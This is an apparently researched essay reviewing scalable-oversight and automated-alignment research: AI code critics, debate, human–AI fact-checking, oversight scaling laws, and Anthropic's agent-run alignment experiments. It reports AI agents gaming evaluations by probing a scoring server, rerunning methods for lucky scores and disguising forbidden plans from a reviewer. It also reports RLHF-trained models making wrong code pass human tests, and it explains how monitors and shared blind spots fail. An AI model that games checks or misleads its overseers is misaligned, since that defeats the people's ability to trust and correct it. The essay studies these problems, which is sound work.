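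Bodkin and colleagues probably meant something narrower. They mention automatic reviews at Anthropic elsewhere in their paper. The progress they cite for scalable oversight comes from research on protocols such as debate, in which models argue before a judge, and the definition they quote from Amodei and colleagues concerns training. OpenAI said in 2024 that it was beginning to bring critics like CriticGPT into its RLHF labelling. Trębacz and colleagues describe automated checks in training and a reviewer for people's daily work, but they don't report that people assisted by critics now supply the judgements used in training.

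Laboratories use AI critics to supervise AI-written code, but this doesn't show that the critics let people reliably supervise work they couldn't judge alone. The engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic can still investigate a comment themselves, given enough time.

### When author and critic miss the same things

OpenAI uses the same underlying model to write and review code. If the model can't recognize some kind of bug, it may write the bug and then approve it. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a second check helps most when its errors are independent of the first check's errors, which is unlikely if the two models share their training data.

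Suppose two checks each miss a bug with probability *m*, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*. The chance that both miss it is

*m*² + *ρ* × *m* × (1 − *m*)

If two checks each miss 20% of bugs, together they miss 4% when their errors are independent. At a correlation of 0.5 they miss 12%, and at a correlation of 1 they miss 20%, so the second check adds nothing.

The evidence suggests that a model's blind spots when writing code and when reviewing it overlap only partly. In *Broken by Default* (2026), researchers asked models to look for security problems in 89 pieces of code that the models had written and a mathematical tool had proved vulnerable to attack. The models recognised 70 of the 89 as vulnerable. The test included no safe code, so it doesn't show how often the models would raise false alarms.

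Trębacz and colleagues found that OpenAI's reviewer caught a larger share of known problems in human-written code than in code by Codex. Blind spots shared by the reviewer and Codex could explain this, but so could a difference in the kinds of bug. An earlier AI reviewer had flagged all the known problems, and people had confirmed them, so the test would leave out any kind of bug that both reviewers miss.

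Using a different model as the critic isn't always a necessary or sufficient remedy. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5 reviewed their own code and each other's. Self-review helped Codex but not Claude, perhaps because Claude had already caught most of what a second look could find. Reviewers also sometimes broke correct code.

Public code reviews can't show how much it helps to have code reviewed by a different model from the one that wrote it. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) notes that the records rarely show which model a product was running, so two products may share a model. It recommends planting known bugs and comparing reviewers that run on the same model as the code's author, a related model and an independent one.

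Research on AI critics can have the same weakness. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested models including Claude Opus 5.5, which also wrote the analysis scripts and the first draft. In one part of the study, Claude models wrote the reference answers and graded the reviews against them, and no person checked the grades. If those models share a blind spot, the grades would probably not reveal it.

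Experts may also turn to AI when a critic's claim is hard to check. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. One praised a criticism based on the raw code, which the expert thought a human reviewer would not have opened. If the criticism was right, the paper's core data were wrong. The critic and the human reviewers would have missed different flaws here, which is the strongest argument for using both. But another expert verified criticisms with Claude Code, so part of the check on one AI system came from another.

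Training could increase the share of a model's errors that its critic misses. Suppose a model makes 100 errors in its code, and the critic can detect 80 of them. If training penalises every error the critic detects, those 80 might fall to 10 while the other 20 remain. The code would then have far fewer errors, but the critic would miss two thirds of them, up from one fifth.

OpenAI tries to limit this risk by keeping the training of the reviewer that people use separate from the checks used to train the code author. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that they have no clean way to measure whether the author is learning to avoid its reviewer. They track how often comments lead to changes, which was 46% for code written entirely by Codex and 53% for human code, and consider the reviewer similarly effective on both. In the example with 100 errors, this rate could be the same before and after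 training, so it would not reveal the problem.

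## People judging a stronger model with an assistant or a debate

An engineer who doubts a critique model's comment can usually check it by running the code. Studying how people might supervise a model that knows more than they do is harder, because researchers can't tell whether the supervision worked unless someone knows the right answers. Researchers therefore need questions that are too hard for the participants but not for everyone.

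### Experts who look only at the end

The sandwiching design that Bowman and colleagues tried, following a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra, uses questions of this kind. The model knows more than the non-experts and less than the experts. The non-experts question or train the model until they are satisfied with its answers. They can't ask the experts for help or read anything the experts have written. The experts then check the results. If they find too many mistakes, the researchers change the method and start again. The aim is a method reliable enough for non-experts to get the right answers the first time, with no expert to correct them.

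Non-experts judging a stronger model are in the position that experts will be in once models know more than experts do. But experts can still catch the non-experts' mistakes, so researchers can learn now which methods fail. The comparison is imperfect because a model that experts can still correct may make cruder errors than one they can't.

Bowman and colleagues simplified the design for their experiment. The non-experts could chat with the model but not retrain it, and multiple-choice questions with known answers replaced the experts.

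### Ten people and an unreliable assistant

Half of the questions came from MMLU, a collection drawn largely from practice tests for school, university and professional exams. The others came from QuALITY, which asks about stories of around 5,000 words. Reading a story would take 15 to 30 minutes, but participants had only five minutes, so they needed the assistant to find information in it. The assistant, a chat model Anthropic built in 2022, often made mistakes. Five people worked on each set of questions, answering 100 with the assistant and then a different 100 without it.

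| | MMLU | QuALITY in five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, combined vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model did much better than people alone or the model alone, even when the model alone wrote out its reasoning twenty times and a scoring model picked the best attempt. Participants said it helped to ask for individual facts before the answer, and to clear the conversation and ask about each option separately. With the stories, they asked for quotations and looked them up.

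These scores leave out two people, one from each group, who had scored 84% and 89% without help. Bowman and colleagues excluded them because sandwiching requires people who know less than the model, but acknowledged that excluding them makes it harder to see cases where the model doesn't help. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which nobody supervising a truly superior model could do. Their accuracy hardly improved as they went along, so seeing the answers probably didn't matter much.

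The participants' overconfidence is more worrying. When their combined vote was at the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right on only 81% of the MMLU questions and 88% of the QuALITY questions. Some participants had accepted plausible-sounding false claims that they could not check.

### Knowing when to defer

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the data from this experiment. On MMLU, participants were significantly less likely to answer correctly when they had exchanged more than one round of messages with the model. One might expect the opposite if careful cross-examination had produced the high scores, though people may also have talked longer about harder questions.

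Recchia and colleagues suggest that a much simpler strategy explains part of the success: people answered the questions they knew and copied the model's answer to the rest. A rough calculation, which is not theirs, shows how far this could go. Each question has four options, so someone who knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the others scores

*k* + (1 − *k*)/4

on average. People alone scored 57.2%, which implies that *k* was about 43%. If they had replaced their guesses with the model's answers, which were also right 57.2% of the time, they would have scored

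0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 75.6%

and the actual score was 75.4%. The close match is partly luck. The calculation assumes that people know exactly which answers they know and that the model does as well on the other questions as on these, and both assumptions are generous. But it shows that people could have got this result without catching a single error by the model on a question they couldn't answer themselves.

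This matters because the strategy gets less useful as models improve. If the model is right a share *m* of the time, the strategy beats the model alone by *k* × (1 − *m*). The gain was 18 points in 2022, but it would be only 2 points with a model that is right 95% of the time, and zero with a model that correctly answers every question its supervisors can.

Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that the strategy does not explain the result on QuALITY, where the same calculation gives 72% but people scored 77%. They had the story in front of them and could check the model's quotations against it, which is closer to real supervision than deciding when to trust the model.

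### More research and more confidence

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions on topics that participants were unlikely to know anything about. The questions each had two possible answers and covered contract law, evidence law, medicine or surgery, and Lojban, an invented language.

In the first experiment, 192 people each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5. The model answered three of the four correctly when asked directly, so participants would have scored 75% by copying its answers. They were right 55% of the time before talking to it and 71% afterwards.

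In 72 cases, participants got the right answer even though the model's direct answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model gave the correct answer during the conversation. In 40, participants got the model to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from what it told them, or both. A supervisor should ideally do this, but Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions won't work on a model that is wrong in a consistent way or is good at deceiving people.

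The second experiment gave people more time and let them check the model's answers online. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions, researching each one for about twenty minutes after seeing GPT-4's answer and explanation. They knew the answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and the actual figure was again 75%. Half of the freelancers also got a list of things to look up, written by GPT-4. For a Lojban translation, for example, the list included the exact meaning of the two verbs that distinguished the options.

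The list didn't help, since those who had it were right 73% of the time and those who didn't were right 74% of the time. Ten other people who did the same research without seeing any AI answers also averaged 73%. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, better than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. The group was small, and Recchia and colleagues didn't assign people to it at random, but these results show no sign that the AI's answer added anything to twenty minutes of searching.

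On average, research made the freelancers more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Someone who weighs evidence correctly should become less confident in wrong answers, on average, as she learns more. Imagine that each explanation makes five claims and that one of the five is false whenever the answer is wrong. She starts out 75% confident and checks one claim at random. If the claim holds up, her confidence should rise to

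0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.8) ≈ 79%

and if it doesn't, her confidence should fall to zero. When the answer is wrong, the claim still holds up four times out of five, so her confidence averages 0.8 × 79%, or about 63%. It should therefore fall by 12 points.

Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. The freelancers may have become more confident whenever they found support for any of GPT-4's claims, without considering that a wrong answer also contains many true claims. Misleading websites could also have raised their confidence, since confusing material online may be why GPT-4 got some questions wrong. Confidence in wrong answers still rose in a later group of participants who earned $15 for each correct answer.

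Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) stress in the published version that their failure to find a benefit "say[s] little regarding the promise of scalable oversight more broadly". They tested only simple methods on questions with two options. Some participants may not have tried very hard, and experts thought that only about 40% of GPT-4's suggestions for research would help a non-expert. A better assistant might well have made a difference.

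They also argue that future experiments should use a tougher comparison, in which a method has to do better than showing people the model's preferred answer and its argument for it, since a supervisor will often know or be able to guess what the model thinks. In 2025 they knew of no published test in which human judges had met this standard with a modern frontier model.

### Evidence without the verdict

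A few months later, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, found a form of help that worked better than showing people the model's verdict and confidence. People and an AI fact-checker judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Gemini were accurate. The fact-checker splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, explains what they imply and gives a verdict. It was right 87.7% of the time. The people, who were not selected for fact-checking skill, were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote.

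The AI system was much less accurate when its confidence was low, so people could still improve the results. The system judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of usable verdicts that agreed. On the 280 sentences where this was 62% or less, the system was right 60.5% of the time and people's majority vote was right 71.3%. Letting people decide those 280 and the AI system decide the rest gave an overall accuracy of 89.3%. The real gain may be slightly smaller, because Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off after seeing which cut-offs worked best on these sentences.

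They then tested whether the AI system could help people with the sentences it was unsure about. Ten separate groups of about 70 people saw different parts of its output, or none of it. Without help, individuals were right on 69.3% of the 280 difficult sentences. Those who saw only the search results and selected quotations were right on 73.3%. No other form of help produced a statistically significant improvement.

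Adding the explanation and verdict made people more accurate when the AI system was right, but less accurate when it was wrong. When people saw everything except the confidence score, they were right on 86% of the sentences the system had judged correctly, compared with 71.3% without help. But they did significantly worse than unaided people on the sentences it had got wrong, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Showing the verdict and confidence without the explanation also led people to trust the system too much, but the evidence was unclear for the verdict alone.

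When people saw only the AI system's evidence, without its verdict, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the system was right, and was no lower where it was wrong (64.0% compared with 61.5%). The system can apparently select useful quotations even when its conclusion is wrong. A supervisor who sees the quotations without the verdict has to draw her own conclusion, and may notice that they support the opposite one.

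When Jain and colleagues repeated the evidence-only condition with more ratings per sentence and took majority votes, the combined accuracy of people and AI reached 91.3%, up from 89.3% when the people were unaided. Some of this gain may have come from practice, because people from the earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, when the raters had more experience, unaided people and the AI system together reached 90.3%, and the evidence no longer helped. Showing the whole output, with the verdict and confidence, made people less accurate.

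An assistant's usefulness therefore depends on who is using it, and a laboratory can't test it once and assume that the result will last. Its usefulness also depends on the subject. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) combined human and AI judgements on a wider range of tasks and gained only 0.4 percentage points over AI alone. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the items, so even a perfect rule for choosing between their judgements could have gained only 8.9 points.

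### Two models and a judge

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two models argue for opposing answers, a less capable judge decides which is right, and training rewards the winner. Each model therefore has a reason to point out flaws in the other's argument, which a judge with a single adviser would have to find herself.

Debate could work even when the judge can't check the whole answer. For example, two models disagree about the sum of 1,024 numbers, and the judge has no time to add them up. She asks both models for the sum of each half. Because their totals differ, they must disagree about at least one half, so she picks that half and repeats the process. After ten rounds, they disagree about a single number, which she can look up. If its opponent is honest and competent, the model that gave the wrong total has to make a false claim that she can check.

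Many disputes don't break down so neatly. Whether a research direction is promising may depend on a hundred weak considerations, none of which would settle the matter alone. The judge must then rely on true arguments being more convincing than false ones.

Experiments in 2024 compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) varied the strength of the arguing models. Judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, so they were less accurate when a strong consultant argued for a wrong answer. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy.

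Early experiments of this kind mostly used reading tasks in which the models could see a text that the judge couldn't. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images, and used weaker language models in place of human judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the researchers randomly assigned the consultant to argue for the right or the wrong answer.

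That condition puts consultancy at a disadvantage, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, whereas a real model would normally argue for the answer it thinks is right. When Kenton and colleagues let the consultant choose its side, debate no longer had a consistent overall advantage. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy when the stronger model's own answer was wrong, and worse when it was right.

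Whether debate improves overall accuracy depends on how often the model is wrong. If debate raises accuracy by 10 points when the model is wrong and lowers it by 5 points when the model is right, it helps overall only if the model is wrong more than a third of the time. Models are usually wrong less often than that on questions people would ask them. A supervisor may still prefer debate if missing an error does much more harm than rejecting a correct answer.

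Human judges have shown something similar. In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, half of the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before chatting with it, which resembles a single-round debate. Reading the arguments made no significant difference to their overall accuracy, but they were right more often when the model's direct answer was wrong, with no sign of a corresponding loss when it was right. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, so it needs repeating.

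Jain and colleagues also showed one group of fact-checkers two complete arguments, one for each verdict. This stopped them from trusting the AI system too much but didn't make them more accurate, even when the system's own verdict was right. They may have ignored both arguments. Showing fact-checkers only the quotations worked significantly better.

Newer evidence casts doubt on the idea that the truth has a natural advantage. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) measured how often language models changed people's minds in conversation. When people were unsure, the models were equally persuasive whether they argued for the truth or a falsehood. Arguing for a falsehood worked less well only on people already confident of the truth. But people were at least 90% confident in just 21% of their initial answers, and 45% of those answers were wrong.

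A supervisor who needs help is usually unsure, so she may have little protection against a persuasive model that is wrong. But those conversations had no second model to object, so the result is stronger evidence against relying on a single adviser than against debate. An opponent might restore the truth's advantage by pointing to something the supervisor can check, though she would still have to guess if both sides only sounded convincing.

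### What happens as the gap grows

Most of these experiments test one or a few gaps in ability between the supervisor and the model. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how the chance of success changes as the gap grows. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and a more capable opponent, and give each player an Elo rating, as in chess. The overseer wins with probability

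*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*ₒ − *E*ᵥ)/400))

where *E*ᵥ is the overseer's rating at that particular game and *E*ₒ is the opponent's. Equal ratings give a 50% chance, and an overseer who is 400 points behind has about a 9% chance.

Engels and colleagues measure general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. A model rated 400 points higher there may not be 400 points stronger at the game. They assume that a model's rating at a game stays flat until the model is capable enough to play, then rises in a straight line with general ability, and flattens once further ability makes no difference. As models improve, the outcome depends on whether the overseer's or the opponent's rating at the game rises faster with general ability.

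They fitted these lines to games between language models. In a debate game with questions about common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at winning. This is encouraging, because it suggests that a judge can improve without debaters becoming harder to judge. In another game, one model hid a malicious function in a program and another looked for it. The attackers improved faster than the overseers, mainly because more capable attackers more often wrote a malicious function that worked, though those functions were no harder to spot.

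Engels and colleagues also consider a chain, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees an even stronger one. Smaller gaps between models make each step easier, but every step has to succeed. If each of three steps works 90% of the time, all three work only 73% of the time. For each game, they calculated the number of steps that gives the best overall chance of success.

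With a general gap of 400 points, the best chance of success in the debate game was 51.7%, barely above the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin. In the other three games, the best chances were between 9.4% and 13.5%, but a player acting at random would almost never win those games.

These figures are useful mainly as a warning that a method can work at a small gap and fail at a larger one. They come from straight lines fitted to results from simplified games, and the opponents were ordinary models told to deceive. A model trained to deceive might play differently. Recchia and colleagues also question the encouraging result for judges, because the questions in the debate game didn't get harder as the models improved. The more capable judges may simply have known more of the answers. If so, there is no reason to expect the same improvement on questions that no judge can answer alone.

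### When training rewards being convincing

Training can also unintentionally make a model harder to supervise. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback makes it harder for people to tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. It compared people's judgements with known answers before and after the training.

After training, the models were better at convincing people that wrong answers were right. On programming tasks, they learned to write programs that were partly incorrect but passed every test the human evaluators had designed. Their code was less readable and contained fewer of the common errors people usually look for. An evaluator who used the same checks as before would find fewer problems and might conclude that the code had improved.

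The researchers used ordinary training methods and did not ask the models to deceive anyone. This makes the problem hard to prepare for. A laboratory might test its detection methods on models deliberately trained to mislead people, but the paper found that success on those models poorly predicts success on models that became misleading by accident.

It also means that many oversight experiments may be too easy. The assistants in them make mistakes, but nobody has trained them to persuade the particular people judging to accept those mistakes. The researcher Fabien Roger argued in 2024 that a fair comparison should include such training, where the model chooses an answer, argues for it and earns a reward based on how much the judge believes it. Neither Kenton and colleagues nor Recchia and colleagues trained their models this way, yet the methods they tested still did not reliably beat a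 single model arguing for the answer it preferred.

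## AI agents that do alignment research

A model that has learned to make wrong answers convincing would be especially risky in alignment research, because developers would use its findings to train the next model. Yet in 2022 OpenAI proposed having AI systems do almost all of this research.

### OpenAI's plan

In *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), OpenAI planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research faster and better than people. It chose this goal because nobody knew an alignment method that would keep working however capable models became, and OpenAI thought finding one would be very hard. Researchers would move from doing the research to reviewing it with AI help, and each generation of models would help align the next.

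In July 2023 OpenAI formed a team, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, to carry out the plan. According to *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), the team had four years to build a trustworthy, human-level AI alignment researcher and use it to solve alignment for superintelligent systems. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, and Leike moved to Anthropic, which has since run the largest experiments in automated alignment research discussed here.

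Using AI agents for alignment research works only if people can check that research. Developers who can tell good research from bad can discard the bad and train a model to produce more of the good. If they can't, training rewards whatever impresses them, and mistakes end up in the next model. OpenAI believed that evaluating alignment research was "substantially easier than producing it", especially with help from an AI assistant. It also acknowledged that an assistant's subtle biases could grow when people rely on it for evaluation, and that the least capable model able to help might already be too dangerous if not properly aligned.

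### GPT-4 explains GPT-2

An early attempt scored the work instead of relying on human review. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills et al., 2023) used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller OpenAI model from 2019. A neuron here is a unit of the network that produces a number, called its activation, for each piece of text the model reads. Nobody assigns these units a meaning, so researchers have to work out what each one responds to.

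GPT-4 first read passages marked with a neuron's activations and wrote a short explanation, such as "names of countries". It then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activations on new text. Finally, a program compared the predictions with the real activations. The score was essentially the correlation between the two, so 1 meant a perfect match and 0 meant no relationship.

Suppose a neuron responds only to "Canada", but GPT-4 explains it as "names of countries". For the words "Canada beat France again", the real activations might be 10, 0, 0 and 0, and the predictions 10, 0, 10 and 0. The correlation is 0.58, so the explanation gets partial credit.

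GPT-4 explained all 307,200 neurons, but most of its explanations scored poorly. Just over 1,000, or about one in 300, scored at least 0.8. Explanations by human contractors also scored poorly, so GPT-4's limits were not the only problem. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which no short phrase can capture. Even a high-scoring explanation described only when a neuron was active, not what the network used it for. But the scores let researchers find the promising explanations without reading all of them.

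### Can people judge research they couldn't do?

Most alignment research has no such score. Leike (2022) argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that people could still check it. His first premise was that people only have to align a system that is better than they are at alignment research, rather than align a superintelligence themselves. His second was that judging work is easier than producing it in most fields, including research, so people should make faster progress by judging AI systems' research than by doing the research themselves.

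His closest evidence came from the NeurIPS conference. Writing a paper takes at least 1,000 hours, by his estimate, and four reviews take about 12 hours in total. Even so, two separate committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because committees reject most papers. If each accepts a quarter, two committees choosing at random would agree

0.25² + 0.75² ≈ 63%

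of the time. Quick reviews contain some information, but a laboratory would want a much more reliable check before training a model on the results.

Leike did not claim that his examples proved the principle for alignment. He argued that if alignment research were no easier to judge than to produce, human researchers would also struggle, because anyone who solved the problem would be unable to convince the others. He also acknowledged that adversarial work may be much harder to check. For example, someone can plant a backdoor in a model by controlling only the randomness used in training, and a reviewer who doesn't know this could approve the code.

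John Wentworth (2023) replied to plans of this kind in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* He starts with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some of them in green ink. Wentworth thinks that people who try to delegate the alignment of systems much smarter than themselves would be like this client, too confused to ask for the right thing or to tell a real expert from a fraud.

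Wentworth gives the example of someone who asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of its plan. The model produces the kind of text that usually follows such a question. A colleague inspects the model's internal workings and finds no attempt to deceive, so their boss trusts the answer. None of them realises that the answer is unrelated to the plan's actual effects. They can't correct the mistake by trial and error, because they don't know they have made one. He concludes that people who hope to delegate alignment research should first get better at it themselves, especially the parts that matter for systems smarter than humans.

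In a review below Wentworth's post, a reader objects that it is easier to understand an idea than to invent it, and argues that otherwise someone who solved alignment would persuade no more people than someone with a wrong solution. This is a good objection when the work comes from someone trying to be understood, but a weaker one when training has shaped the work to win approval. A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment* points out that selecting research that looks promising to reviewers also selects research that fools them.

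Much of this disagreement depends on what feedback the reviewer gets. An airline executive who doesn't understand aerodynamics can still learn from a test whether a new plane flies. But if she had to approve the design before anyone could test it, and the first flight carried everyone she knew, Wentworth's argument would be hard to dismiss.

### Which alignment work gives clear feedback

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) divides research into three kinds according to how people evaluate its quality.

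In "number go up" research, a score shows whether something improved. For example, developers can measure how often a model flatters users or cheats on its tasks, and try to reduce it. Ordinary experimental science needs more judgement, because people have to decide whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean. But scientists have a good record of settling such questions by making predictions, testing them and running further experiments. Carlsmith thinks a lot of alignment research is experimental science of this kind.

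Conceptual research relies on thinking and argument alone, such as working out what could go wrong with systems nobody has built yet or deciding whether an overall safety strategy makes sense. *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* describes a 2021 dispute between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano about how suddenly AI would advance. Onlookers were confused about who was right, and AI systems could produce many more arguments like theirs.

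Carlsmith therefore suggests automating the experimental work first and using it to improve the methods for judging the rest. Agents could run large numbers of experiments on debate, on detecting deception or on reading a model's internal workings. He is cautiously optimistic that people can build an AI that does alignment research as well as top human experts without major conceptual advances that experiments can't test, but he expects safe superintelligence to require such advances.

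This order of work answers part of Wentworth's objection, because the client can learn from experiments before having to judge anything untestable. But researchers develop oversight methods on questions with known answers, and would then have to trust those methods on questions whose answers are unknown.

### Nine agents and a weak teacher

Weak-to-strong supervision is a way of studying that last problem with a score. Researchers train a stronger model on the judgements of a weaker one, which stands in for a human supervisor, and hope the stronger model will do better than its teacher. They measure success by the performance gap recovered:

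(student taught by the weak model − weak model) / (student taught with correct answers − weak model)

For example, the weak model might be right 60% of the time, a student it teaches 65%, and a student taught with correct answers 80%. The two students beat the weak model by 5 and 20 percentage points, so the result is 5/20, or 0.25.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced in *Automated Alignment Researchers* that it had given this problem to AI agents. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe how nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better training methods, using two small open models as teacher and student. The main task was to predict which of two chat answers people preferred. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings. They couldn't see the correct answers, but could submit predictions to a remote program and get a score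 back.

Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents recovered 0.97 in five days, which took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000 in computing and model use. However, the comparison favours the agents, because they had far more working time and could invent new methods. They could also submit as many predictions as they liked, so some of the gain could come from fitting the test.

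The agents tried to exploit the evaluation. Each test question had two possible answers, so an agent could change one prediction, submit again and see from the score which answer was correct. Agents did this for the five questions they were least sure about. They also tried many random starting points for training, kept the model that did best by chance and used it to train the next one.

Wen and colleagues had also planned to use mathematics and coding tasks, but the agents found ways to solve these without the weak teacher. In mathematics, they relied on the most common answer to a problem, which was often right. In coding, they wrote and ran tests to see which programs worked. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they fixed the ones they found, the agents found others. Limiting submissions stopped the abuse only when the limit was extremely strict, at around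 ten submissions over hundreds of hours.

The researchers then tested two of the agents' methods on the mathematics and coding data, without letting the agents redesign them. The best method worked on both, but the other failed on coding. The researchers also applied one of the leading methods to Claude Sonnet 4 at full scale, using Anthropic's own training systems. It improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they extracted too little information from the larger model, because they tried only one simple way of asking it to choose. The experiment shows that agents can search for methods very effectively when there is a score, but the evidence that those methods will be useful elsewhere is mixed.

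### Ten failures with known tests

A team at Anthropic and its fellowship programme next gave agents problems closer to the everyday work of making a model safe. Earlier in the year Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) had described in *A3* an agent that reduced failures such as sycophancy and political bias through extra training. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) went further in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, published in August, which covers ten failures:

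| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Abandons the truth to agree with the user |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data or tool output |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful steps for an unnecessary advantage |
| Deception | Says what it knows to be false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
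| Social bias | Lets someone's demographic group affect what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for what the user actually wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to improve a small open model. They could choose any training method and create their own data, but each attempt was limited to about 30 minutes on one GPU. They could not use test data or copy the behaviour of a stronger model. Before each attempt, an agent had to write a short paper describing its method, and another AI system compared the paper with the code.

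The agents' score came from three to five public tests of the failure. On each test, Chen and colleagues measured the percentage by which the new method closed the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score. They combined the results with a geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of *n* numbers, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving on only some of the tests. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third gets zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 53%.

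A model can also become safer by becoming useless, so the researchers rejected methods that clearly reduced performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. This check would miss small losses and losses in other abilities.

The researchers hid one more test for each failure from the agents. For all ten failures, the method with the best score also beat the original model on the hidden test. The researchers then used the hidden-test scores to choose among the leading methods, and tried the chosen ones in Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor holds conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The chosen methods beat the original model in almost every comparison. Petri is a cleaner test than the hidden ones because nobody had used its results to select the methods. The methods also kept their benefits on models up to 4.7 times as large. When agents worked towards a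 single test instead of several, the improvement did not generalise.

### Twenty-eight people with one attempt each

For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each person had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The research team implemented the ideas, which covered seven of the ten failures, and scored them the same way as the agents' methods.

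Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while the human ideas closed 20%.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not see their results and try again. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved the safety score and passed the check on general abilities. Someone whose method made a model safer but worse at mathematics might have fixed it on a second attempt, perhaps just by training more gently. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck inflates it. The result is good evidence that a cheap, persistent search beats a single expert guess, but little evidence of who would do better if the experts had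 also had 150 attempts.

The researchers also gave agents human ideas as starting points in 30 runs and let agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well. However, all the agents first read a survey of published research, so even those that chose their own direction could draw on human ideas. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods built on one known approach. In a single trial without the survey, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap instead of 29.4%. In the weak-to-strong experiment, by contrast, giving each agent a different broad direction helped a great deal, so the value of human guidance may depend on the problem.

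Monitoring found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent reran the same method hoping for a higher score, which one agent described in its reasoning as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Others copied a test's format in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of these became a reported method. But the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which also confirmed the cases, so it may have failed to recognise some cheating.

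In a final experiment, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received only part of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the best of more than 50 attempts, which used only about 2,400 examples, scored 65% on a Petri audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. This result is more encouraging than the attempt to transfer a weak-to-strong method to Claude Sonnet 4, but here the agent had been trying to raise the Petri score, so Petri was no longer an independent test.

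The version on Anthropic's blog has a broader title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which leaves out the paper's qualifier "well-characterized". That qualifier matters because people had already identified these failures and built good tests for them.

### Errors that nobody notices

Most of the remaining risk lies in work without such tests. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that alignment research done by AI could fail even if no model sabotages it. Alignment involves judgements that are hard to supervise, so the research could look compelling while containing serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. Developers would then wrongly believe they had aligned a model.

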